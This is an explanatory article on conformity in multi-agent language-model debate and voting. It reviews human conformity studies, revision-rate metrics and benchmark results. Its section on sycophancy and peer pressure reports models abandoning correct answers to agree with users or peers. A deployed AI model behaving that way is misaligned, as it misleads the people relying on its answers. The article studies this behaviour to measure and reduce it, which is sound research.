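# Conformity and collective persuasion among language-model agents in debate and voting

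## How agents debate and vote, and what conformity means

A language model is a program that continues text. With a suitable prompt, it will answer a question, give its reasons and respond to what others have written. An agent is a language model that runs with its own prompt and conversation and gives its own answers. Copies of one model can work on the same question as separate agents and may reach different answers, because each copy produces its text partly at random. Designers group agents in the hope that the group will be right more often than any one member.

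In many such groups, the agents see one another's answers. An agent's peers are the agents whose answers it sees, and it shows conformity when it changes its answer toward the one they give. The term describes only this behaviour, whatever the reason for it, so it covers both an agent that has found its own mistake and an agent that has abandoned a correct answer.

### Voting and debating

The simplest way to combine agents is a majority vote, in which each agent answers alone and the most common answer wins. Voting helps when the agents make mistakes on different questions. If five agents answer a two-option question independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time, and adding more agents raises that figure. If the five agents always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single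 agent.

In a debate, agents also read each other's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that much later work follows. Each agent first solves the problem alone. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The program can repeat this round. The idea comes from how a careful person checks a sum, which is to work it out in two ways, trust the result if they agree, and look for the mistake if they don't.

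In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered that there were 225 gems in all, and another gave the correct total, 595. After reading the other solution, the mistaken agent corrected its count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more reading, it answered 595.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of the ChatGPT of the time for two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent scored 67 percent, a majority vote 69 and debate 82. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 77, 81 and 85, each with a margin of error of about four points, which is as large as debate's lead over voting. On some questions, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.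 They also noted that the agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", perhaps because of their training, and that prompts which made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put both procedures into one notation. Let x be the question, y(i, t) the answer of agent i after round t, and V the rule that returns the most frequent answer. A vote among N agents is then

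V( y(1, 0), …, y(N, 0) ).

In a debate each agent answers again at every round:

y(i, t) = D( x; R(i, t) ).

R(i, t) is the set of answers from the previous round that agent i can see, including its own, and D is one round of reading and answering. After T rounds, the group votes on the answers y(1, T) to y(N, T). A plain vote is therefore a debate with T = 0, which makes it the natural baseline for debate. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a plain vote produced most of the gain that others had attributed to debate.

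### One question, five agents

Suppose five agents try the chest problem. Agents 1 and 2 correctly answer 595, while agents 3, 4 and 5 make a mistake with the emeralds and answer 560. The agents then read one another's responses for one round, and exactly one of them changes its answer.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 595 | 595 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560, by 3 to 2 |
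| If agent 3 changes | 595 | 595 | 595 | 560 | 560 | 595, by 3 to 2 |
| If agent 1 changes | 560 | 595 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560, by 4 to 1 |

Agent 3's change is a beneficial revision, from wrong to right, and by itself it reverses the group's answer. Agent 1's change is a harmful revision, from right to wrong. It doesn't affect the result of this vote, because 560 already had a majority, but it leaves agent 2 facing four peers who all answer 560. If agent 2 also conforms, no agent will still give the correct answer. In a group that began with three right and two wrong, a single harmful revision would have made the majority wrong.

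The agents also face different amounts of opposition. Agent 3 sees two peers on each side, while agent 1 sees one peer who agrees with it and three who don't. If the agents only counted answers, including their own, all five would count three for 560 and settle on it. Debate can correct this group only if the agents sometimes give more weight to the reasoning behind an answer than to the number of agents who give it.

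The final tally cannot show which of these happened. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that adopts a correct answer earns the same score as one that defers to a confident peer. They add that agents are no longer independent once they have read one another's answers, so three matching answers may be three pieces of evidence or one answer and two copies.

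### Asch's lines and the two kinds of influence

Much of the vocabulary used here comes from experiments on people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes one in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud, in order of seating, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of them were confederates of the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing them. People on their own make a mistake less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 subjects under pressure chose the majority's wrong line in 36.8 percent of their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and some yielded nearly every time.

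Subjects made errors on 3.6 percent of trials against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. A single truthful partner cut the errors to a quarter. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, the subject's errors jumped to roughly the level of someone who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Agent 2 would be in the same position as that subject once agent 1 had changed its answer, though experiments would have to show whether a language model reacts as a student did.

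The human result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent with five confederates, which fell to 25 percent when correct answers earned money. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications in which the error rate averaged 25 percent.

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and the ones who had yielded explained why in different ways. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Some said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results, and some had taken the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide.

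In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two forces behind such accounts. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to meet the expectations of others. The two usually occur together, but a person can repeat what the group says without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to please them.

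Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students. Some sat face to face with confederates, while others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so that nobody could see who had answered. Over two series, in which the majority was wrong 24 times in all, the face-to-face students made an average of 7.1 errors in the majority's direction and the anonymous students made 5.9. When the experimenters told anonymous students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.5. Surprisingly, a reward for accuracy had about doubled the errors, though the samples were small. The apparent reason is that the reward made the students feel like a team, since seven of the fifteen in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Students who wrote down their own judgement before they learned the others' answers made fewer than three errors on average, even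 face to face. In multi-agent debate, each agent similarly answers before it reads the others' answers.

Later psychologists also used privacy to separate the two influences. A person who answers in private has little to gain socially from agreeing, so any remaining conformity should be informational. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) describe an Asch-type experiment in which conformity was 43 percent in public and 12.5 percent in private, compared with a 1 percent error rate without group pressure. This suggests that most of the conformity in the line-judging task is normative and a smaller part is informational.

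The distinction between normative and informational influence needs care when applied to language models, because a model may have no wish to belong. Experimenters can still vary the conditions that strengthen each influence in people and count how the models vote. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model one preference and reported that some other participants favoured the other fruit. With four such peers, four of the six models followed them more often when the prompt described a named ballot than when it described an anonymous one. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the names but followed its peers much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. To test informational influence, the prompt said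 the peers had seen the room, and five models followed them more. These vote counts measure how sensitive the models are to the wording of a social situation, but they don't establish whether anything in a model corresponds to a motive.

### Conformity, sycophancy and persuasion

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes partly from training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. The same was true of preference models, which learn to predict which answers people like and are then used to guide a language model's training.

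Conformity means yielding to other agents, whereas sycophancy means yielding to a user. The term "conformity" is neutral, since an agent that adopts its peers' correct answer has also conformed, and its designer would want that. Some recent work treats yielding to users as similarly neutral. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user is one way of revising an answer in light of new information, which models ought to do, and that it becomes a fault when a model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the term "pure sycophancy" for models that give up an answer they held with complete certainty, and distinguishes them from models that yield more readily the less certain they were.

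Researchers do not use "sycophancy" and "conformity" consistently. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) also apply "sycophancy" to agents' behaviour toward each other, defining it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. This definition includes a motive, which a change of answer cannot reveal. There is also an empirical reason to keep the two terms separate. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often 15 models gave in to one authoritative user and how often they gave in to a consensus of three agents. Models that gave in more often to the user also tended to give in more often to the agents, and Zhang and Chen infer a shared mechanism. But the correlation accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation between models, so how often a model gives in to users is at best a rough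 guide to how often it gives in to peers.

Persuasion by argument is one way an agent can come to change its answer. In the chest example, the mistaken agent conformed when it adopted the correct count of rubies, and the other agent's working could have persuaded it. It could also have conformed after seeing only the figure 595, with no argument to persuade it. Batra and colleagues test this difference by showing an agent its peers' full messages, their answers without the reasoning, their reasoning without the final answer line, or nothing from peers, and comparing how far the agent shifts in each case.

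### Scripted peers, live peers and tests of one agent

Many experiments on language models copy Asch's use of scripted confederates. The experimenter writes the peers' answers and pastes them into the prompt. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark that uses this method with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model first answers alone. In another condition, six scripted peers give the same wrong answer before the model replies. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly alone but gets wrong after seeing the peers' answers. The rate was 24 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The small Qwen2-7B had a rate of 95 percent, and it followed correct peers just as often.

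Scripted peers let the experimenter present every model with the same opposition on the same question, and make that opposition as large, as wrong or as unanimous as the design requires. Scripted peers never change their answers in response to the model. Live peers are running agents whose answers respond to the discussion, as in the debates of Du and colleagues. Batra and colleagues also use live peers, with three copies of one model debating over three rounds. Since some answers change even without peer influence, they also run the same agents for three rounds without showing them any peer responses. With live peers, the mistakes are ones models really make, and an agent that changes its answer to match the others may have influenced them first. But no two live discussions are alike, which makes it harder to isolate a cause.

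Live groups are also more work to run than a single model, so developers would like to learn what they can from three kinds of single-agent test, none of which involves live peers. A solo test, such as the opening condition of BenchForm, records how often a model is right when nobody interferes. In a user-pressure test, a simulated user pushes back. The user in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) may appeal to what teachers always said, to expert opinion or to a general consensus, so the pressure sometimes includes the claimed views of other people. A scripted-peer test, as in BenchForm, shows the model scripted answers from several peers.

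For the chest problem, a solo test would estimate how many of the five agents start with 595. A user-pressure test would show whether agent 1 keeps that answer when a person disputes it, and a scripted-peer test would show whether it keeps the answer when three peers disagree and one agrees. In the live group, though, agent 1's reply becomes part of what agent 2 reads next. Anyone who relies on such a group needs to know when its agents will give up right answers, and whether testing one agent at a time can predict this.

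## What a change of answer shows

Suppose agent 1 in the chest problem reads its peers' answers and switches from 595 to 560. The peers may have influenced it. But it might also have switched if the program had only asked it to answer again, either by chance or because it took the request as a sign that something was wrong. Or it might have reacted to the figure 560 in its prompt, regardless of who put it there. Comparing answers before and after reading can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have added conditions that remove the peers or only their names.

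### Harmful and beneficial revision as rates

Let t be the correct answer to a question, a(0) an agent's first answer and a(1) its second. The harmful revision rate H and the beneficial revision rate B are conditional probabilities:

H = P( a(1) ≠ t | a(0) = t )

B = P( a(1) = t | a(0) ≠ t )

H is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and B is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. A switch between two wrong answers counts toward neither, although it can still decide a vote by giving one wrong answer a majority.

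The two rates have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. In the chest group, two agents start right and three start wrong. If one agent on each side changes to the other answer, H is 1/2 and B is 1/3, yet the group still has two correct answers. More generally, if a share p of the answers is right at the start, the share of right answers changes by

(1 − p)B − pH.

The net change in accuracy is positive only when p, the share of answers that are right at the start, is below B/(B + H), where B is the rate at which wrong answers become right and H is the rate at which right answers become wrong. If 80 percent of answers start out right, B must be four times H just to keep accuracy the same. If most answers start out wrong, agents can gain from an exchange even if they are easier to mislead than to correct.

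### Changes that happen without peers

The re-ask control measures how often agents change their answers when nobody has contradicted them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around it in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard academic questions. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, eight of which had no second-round records. The other 1,040 gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

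For every pair, the experimenters then asked for a second answer in three separate calls, each starting from the same first answer. In one call, the agent saw its first answer and a request to reconsider. In another, it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning too. The peers' answers were the real first answers of the other copies, but the peers were not fully live because there was only one round of exchange and none of them responded to the agent.

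The agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers with no peers in view, 46.9 percent after seeing the peers' answers and 50.6 percent after seeing the reasoning too. Hao and colleagues sorted the pairs by what happened in the three calls, checking the re-ask first:

| Behaviour of the agent | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on the re-ask, with no peers shown | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
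| Held on the re-ask, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Some other pattern of change | 143 | – | – | – |
| Kept its first answer in all three calls | 1,687 | – | – | – |

In 3,277 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it was re-asked. In 960 of these, or 29.3 percent, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for this group.

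The top row of the table also shows why comparing counts can give a different result from comparing rates. On the re-ask alone, the harmful rate was 23.6 percent and the beneficial rate 22.2 percent, so right answers became wrong slightly more often than wrong answers became right. Corrections still outnumbered new mistakes by 727 to 452, because only 1,918 of the 5,200 first answers were right. The share of right answers rose from 36.9 to 42.2 percent without peers, and reached 45.9 percent when agents read their peers' reasoning. Without a re-ask control, the whole nine-point gain would have looked like the effect of peers, although more than half of it came from asking twice.

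Seeing peers' answers apparently leads agents to change some answers and to keep others they would otherwise have changed. Subtracting the rate of change on the re-ask from the rate after agents saw their peers' answers gives a net effect of about ten points, which doesn't show how many answers moved in each direction. Of the 2,436 answers that changed after the agents saw their peers' answers, 1,342 had also changed on the re-ask and 1,094 had not. Another 581 answers changed on the re-ask but not after the agents saw their peers' answers.

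The 29.3 percent figure rests on a single re-ask, and an unsteady agent can keep its answer by luck in one call and change it in the next. Since the peers are copies of the same model, an agent that changes its answer will often land on one that a peer gave. The re-ask partly separates steady agents from unsteady ones. Among pairs that changed on the re-ask, 70 percent also changed after seeing the peers' answers, compared with 33 percent of the pairs that had held. A second re-ask of the 3,277 steady pairs would show how many of the 960 adoptions would have happened without the peers. The 29.3 percent figure probably overstates the peers' influence on steady agents, and it leaves out any influence on unsteady ones.

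How often a model changes its answer in the control condition also depends on the wording of the prompt. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues found that identical first calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4 percent of comparisons. When they showed the model its earlier answer and told it to answer again, it changed its answer 8.8 percent of the time. Telling it to reconsider nearly doubled that rate, to 16.7 percent.

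How often an agent changes its answer also depends on whether it can see its earlier one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tend to keep a choice when they can see they made it. When the experimenters hid that choice and gave them opposing advice, models changed their answers up to 85 percent of the time.

The rate of changed answers on the re-ask varies even more between models than between wordings. On MMLU-Pro questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers on the re-ask, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8 percent, after it saw its peers' answers. One model's re-ask rate therefore can't be used for another, and for Qwen3-Plus the raw rate of change after seeing peers' answers would be almost useless for measuring the peers' influence.

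A more thorough remedy is to ask the same question many times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model first filled the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times, to show which words it produced without being given options. It then answered multiple-choice versions of the same sentences, 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of scripted group. Each question offered two candidate words and two fillers, and the scripted peers all chose the candidate the model had picked less often alone. The paper measures how much the group raises that word's share of the model's choices.

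With ten scripted peers, the share rose by 49 points on average for a word the model sometimes wrote unprompted, by 30 points for a word it had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and not at all for a word far in meaning. The shift toward words the models already used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These changes are too large to be sampling noise, so current frontier models do conform, at least on this narrow task. However, the sentences have no single right answer, so none of these shifts is a harmful revision. The group prompts also always attributed the words to other participants, so it is unclear whether the models were responding to the participants or to the words themselves.

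### The same answer with no speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) kept the wording of the messages but removed the participants. They tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven reasoning and factual-knowledge datasets. They recorded the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than sampling an answer. The same prompt therefore always yields the same answer, so any change between the first reading and the second comes from the text in between.

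That text was usually six lines asserting a wrong option, the one the model itself had rated the most likely mistake. In the no-speaker condition, each line read "The answer is X", under a heading which stated only that the text had appeared before the final answer. Other conditions credited the same option to numbered people, to named peers who spoke conversationally, or to a panel of expert professors. The harmful revision rates, pooled over models and datasets, were as follows:

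| Text before the second answer | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong option, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, with each line worded differently | 65.9% |
| A wrong option from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong option from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
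| A wrong option from an expert panel | 79.4% |

The reminders did twice as much harm as a plain re-ask, so any extra text can make the models change some right answers. The invalid-option control asserts an option that doesn't exist, such as E on a question that stops at D, to test whether the models react to anything that looks like an answer. It did no more harm than the reminders, so the models need a real option to move to. The paraphrase control rewords each line to test whether the models mechanically copy a repeated string. The rewording made almost no difference.

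In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran a similar check with live peers. Ten copies of a small model revised their answers after reading one another's reasoning, reasoning about unrelated problems, or nothing from peers. For Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic, an average of 73 percent of agents gave the most common answer after revising alone, 71 percent after reading unrelated reasoning and 84 percent after a real debate, so relevant content rather than a longer prompt brought these agents together.

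Hu and Qu also hid the answer options and let two of the models reply in their own words. Unattributed text still increased harmful revisions, but by less than half as much as in the multiple-choice test. The harmful revision rate was 75.4 percent with the text, but it was already about 49 percent when the models were simply asked again, so the text added some 26 points.

When the six unattributed lines asserted the correct answer, 25.7 percent of initially right answers still became wrong. Part of the 66.5 percent may therefore be answers that changed because the inserted block disrupted the model, not because the model adopted what the block asserted.

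The repetition control compared one line repeated several times with the same number of lines from differently named speakers. Hu and Qu ran it on two models and two datasets, where rates were generally higher. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6 percent of right answers, and six copies of it overturned 74.7 percent. One named speaker overturned 51.3 percent, and six overturned 62.7 percent, still fewer than the single unattributed line. Hu and Qu rightly take this as a warning that a count of agreeing sources is poor evidence of independent agreement. Repetition doesn't drive the effect, since six copies of the line overturned fewer answers than one did.

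### Whether unattributed text is a social influence

After subtracting the re-ask rate, the unattributed lines account for 56 points of harmful revision and the expert panel for 69. About four-fifths of the panel's effect therefore remains when no speaker is named. This criticism of earlier benchmarks is hard to dispute, because an experiment that always names a speaker cannot measure the effect of the lines alone.

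The speaker can still matter. Adding a name to a single line cut the line's effect by 40 points, so the models did take the name into account, and on average it made them more resistant. The average also hides opposite reactions from different models. Attributing the wrong answer to numbered people raised harmful revision from 68.6 to 77.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 91.8 to 60.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

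Whether the condition really lacks a speaker is also debatable, because a model trained on human text may treat an unsigned assertion as coming from someone. Hu and Qu tested this by varying the apparent origin of the wrong answer. The rate of harmful revision was 80.4 percent when the answer appeared in a retrieved reference, 74.8 percent in an unknown web page and 67.7 percent in a corrupted log. In a smaller test on two models, prefixes that credited the answer to a person, a database, an expert or a reference all gave rates between 85 and 99 percent, while a prefix that called it an unrelated random string gave 52 percent.

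Hu and Qu interpret the result as showing that the models treat the text as evidence and weigh it by its apparent source. This would be close to what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. The drop for the random string supports that interpretation. But a line labelled as random and unrelated is not evidence, and it still overturned half of the right answers, compared with 7.5 percent when the same two models were simply asked again. Something cruder than weighing evidence also seems to affect the answers, perhaps just that an option becomes more probable once the prompt has asserted it.

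In other experiments, changing who a text was attributed to affected the agent's answer even though the words stayed the same. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's previous answer and a disagreeing peer's response in the agent's prompt, so that each appeared to be the other's. In three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, labeling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would choose that response's answer over the other one by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving the text within the prompt had almost no effect. Naming the voters also affected the fruit votes that Bito and colleagues staged, but that task has no correct answer, so social wording may have more influence there.

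Whether the effect of unattributed text counts as social depends on the purpose. A psychologist studying whether models defer to others should subtract it, since it appears even when no one else is mentioned. For the designer of a debate it still matters, because peers put the wrong answer in the agent's prompt. Agent 1 abandons 595 because agents 3, 4 and 5 wrote 560, and the group is just as wrong even if an anonymous note would have had the same effect. As a description of behaviour, conformity covers the whole change. The no-speaker condition shows how much of that change a designer could hope to remove by hiding who said what. In Hu and Qu's tests, hiding the speakers would often have made matters worse.

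### Whether peers mislead more than they correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both harmful and beneficial changes of answer in one experiment, with the same 2,500 questions and four of the same small models. Each model answered, saw the answers of six scripted peers without any reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the harmful rate rose about 47 points from the baseline, from 15.6 to 62.9 percent. When all six agreed on the correct answer, the beneficial rate rose about 19 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

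| Model | Harmful rate, mixed peers | Harmful rate, all wrong | Beneficial rate, mixed peers | Beneficial rate, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Not all the models fit the paper's title. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group nearly every time, whether the group was right or wrong, and its rate of beneficial changes rose less only because it started at 55.6 percent. For Mistral-7B, correct peers raised the rate of change more than incorrect peers did. Llama-3.1-8B showed the clearest imbalance between the two, and Gemma-2-9B hardly changed its answers in response to either.

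The baseline is a large part of the explanation. In the mixed condition, the correct answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so the group helps agents keep right answers and correct wrong ones. This lowers the harmful baseline and raises the beneficial one. Switching to six wrong peers is then a much bigger change than switching to six correct ones, because it removes all three correct votes and makes the group unanimous for a wrong answer, while six correct peers only add three votes to an answer that was already ahead.

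A later experiment by Hu and Qu, two of the same authors, used a more neutral baseline, a plain re-ask, and the imbalance disappeared. When the lines had no speaker, wrong ones raised harmful revision by 56.2 points and correct ones raised beneficial revision by 55.5. The increases were 47.1 and 47.9 for numbered people, and 69.1 and 70.8 for the expert panel. The experiment used the same questions and the same kind of pressure, but it wasn't an exact repetition because it added two smaller models and read answers from probabilities. It also slightly favoured harmful revision, since the wrong lines promoted the mistake each model was most prone to make.

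Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the peers in their experiment gave no reasons, and a bare answer may make a model doubt itself without showing it how to solve a problem it got wrong. Second, harmful revision can occur only on questions the model first got right, and beneficial revision only on those it first got wrong, which are probably harder. Both explanations are plausible, but both would also apply to Hu and Qu's experiment, where harmful and beneficial revision were about equal.

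In the debates of Hao and colleagues, the imbalance runs the other way once agents with no correct peer answer to adopt are excluded from those that started wrong. Among agents that held steady when re-asked, 20.1 percent of those that started right adopted a wrong peer answer, and 19.3 percent of those that started wrong adopted the correct one. However, 49 percent of the steady agents that started wrong had no peer with the correct answer. Among the 920 that had at least one correct peer, 37.9 percent adopted the correct answer.

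The two rates also need adjusting for peer support, because agents with supporting peers yield less often. Among agents with the right answer, 52 percent had three supporting peers, compared with 29 percent of the wrong agents that had a chance of correction. Hao and colleagues therefore computed both rates separately for agents with zero, one, two or three supporting peers, and averaged them with the same weights for both groups. The adjusted rates were 24.4 percent for harmful adoption and 33.1 percent for beneficial adoption. When agents could also read their peers' reasoning, the rates were 32.1 and 40.4 percent.

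The separate rates partly reconcile the two papers. With three supporters, agents adopted a wrong answer in 6.3 percent of cases and the correct one in 18.9 percent. With no supporters, they adopted a wrong answer more often than the correct one, at 68.4 versus 60.1 percent, and the gap grew to 95.9 versus 75.8 percent when reasoning was visible. An agent with no supporters is in much the same position as the models Qu and colleagues tested, which faced six scripted peers who all disagreed with them. In that position, Hao's agents were also easier to mislead than to correct.

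That comparison is somewhat biased against the correct answer, however. If no peer shares a correct agent's answer, every peer is wrong, and switching to any of their answers is harmful. But a wrong agent whose answer no peer shares may have one correct peer and three that made other mistakes, and only a switch to the correct peer's answer counts as a benefit.

The origin of the answers probably matters too. In Hao's study, the peers were copies of the agent, so the correct answer was one that the same model had just produced, whereas a scripted correct answer may be one the model would never have reached. The models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study moved furthest toward words they already used. If the same holds for factual questions, a model should be easier to correct when its copies disagree than when it reliably gets the question wrong. Nobody has yet directly varied the origin of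 the answers while holding the peers' support constant.

In Hao's experiments, strict conformity produced at least as many corrections as new mistakes in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but the difference was statistically clear only in the main setting, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Together, the experiments give little support to a general rule in either direction. A lone correct agent facing unanimous opposition is at real risk of switching to a wrong answer, and a wrong agent with a correct peer has a fair chance of being corrected.

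Agreement on a mistake does harm that neither rate measures. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8 percent of initially wrong answers changed to the peers' answer when six peers gave the same wrong one, compared with about 20 percent when no wrong answer had a majority. Those answers were wrong before and after the change, but scattered errors had become a shared one, which a majority vote can no longer correct.

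In live debate, whether agents correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandon right ones depends on the model and the task. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates from one round to the next. On hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 18.8 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.9 percent of its right ones. On difficult academic questions, the figures were 18.9 and 12.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones on both tasks. Ministral-3-8B's two rates were close on the academic questions, but on arithmetic it abandoned 70 percent of its right answers and corrected 10.7 percent of its wrong ones. All these rates include changes that would have happened if the models had simply been asked again. At Ministral's arithmetic rates, another round of debate lowers the share of right answers if that share is already above about 13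 percent. For Qwen on the same problems, the threshold is about 73 percent.

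## What makes an agent yield

BenchForm, the benchmark from Weng and colleagues, varies both what the peers answer now and how well they answered before. Each question goes to a model under five protocols:

| Protocol | Peers' answers to earlier questions | Peers' answer to the current question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | no peers | no peers |
| Correct Guidance | no earlier questions | correct |
| Wrong Guidance | no earlier questions | wrong |
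| Trust | correct | wrong |
| Doubt | wrong | correct |

All six scripted peers give the same answer. In the Trust and Doubt protocols, five other questions come before the current one. The prompt doesn't include the correct answers, so the model has to judge for itself how accurate its peers have been.

Weng and colleagues tested eleven models. The table gives the conformity rate (the share of right answers lost) for nine of them under three of the protocols. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters.

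| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

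A record of correct earlier answers made wrong peers more persuasive to GPT-4o and to every open model of 70 billion parameters or more, although the difference for Qwen2-72B was under two points. The same record made wrong peers slightly less persuasive to the four smaller models, perhaps because those models often couldn't tell that the earlier answers were right.

The Doubt column covers cases where all six peers give the correct answer and the model would have given it too, but the model still answers incorrectly. BenchForm counts these cases in the conformity rate, although they are the opposite of conformity. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to distrust peers more readily than to trust them. But a prompt full of wrong answers might also cause errors for reasons unrelated to distrust, and BenchForm has no condition that shows those answers without peers.

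One follow-up test makes distrust a less likely explanation. Three of the six peers were given the opposite history, so they had been right before and were wrong now. If Llama3-70B judged peers by their record, it should have adopted those three peers' wrong answer. Instead, its rate of harmful revision fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent.

The benchmark's independence rate is the share of initially right answers that stay right under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. It was 19.6 percent for Qwen2-7B, 28.6 for Llama3-70B, 56.1 for Llama3.1-405B and 57.6 for Qwen2-72B, the highest of all. Given their results under Doubt, the rate can be no higher than 9 percent for Llama3.1-8B and 27 percent for Llama3.1-70B, even though Llama3.1-70B resisted plain wrong guidance better than any other model in the table.

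### Longer exposure and larger groups

Most of the effect of peers' track record appears after one earlier question. Llama3-70B abandoned 14.7 percent of its right answers when its peers were wrong and there was no history, 33.9 percent after the peers had answered one earlier question correctly, and 44.4 percent after five. In the Doubt condition, the increase from one earlier question to five was about seven points. The effect was smaller for Qwen2-72B, whose independence rate fell only from 61.1 to 57.6 percent as the history grew from one question to five.

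Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority for these two models. They always showed six peers, so a smaller majority meant more dissenters. Yielding generally rose with the size of the majority, and it jumped when the majority grew from five to six, which removed the last dissenter. The researchers attribute the jump to unanimity, which would match what Asch found in people.

However, the dissenters also had a different history from the majority. In the Trust protocol, the one peer who now gave the correct answer had been wrong on every earlier question. That might explain why Qwen2-72B yielded in 39.9 percent of cases with one dissenter and about 30 percent with none. The jump from five opponents to six therefore combines the effects of the number of opponents, their unanimity and the dissenter's reputation.

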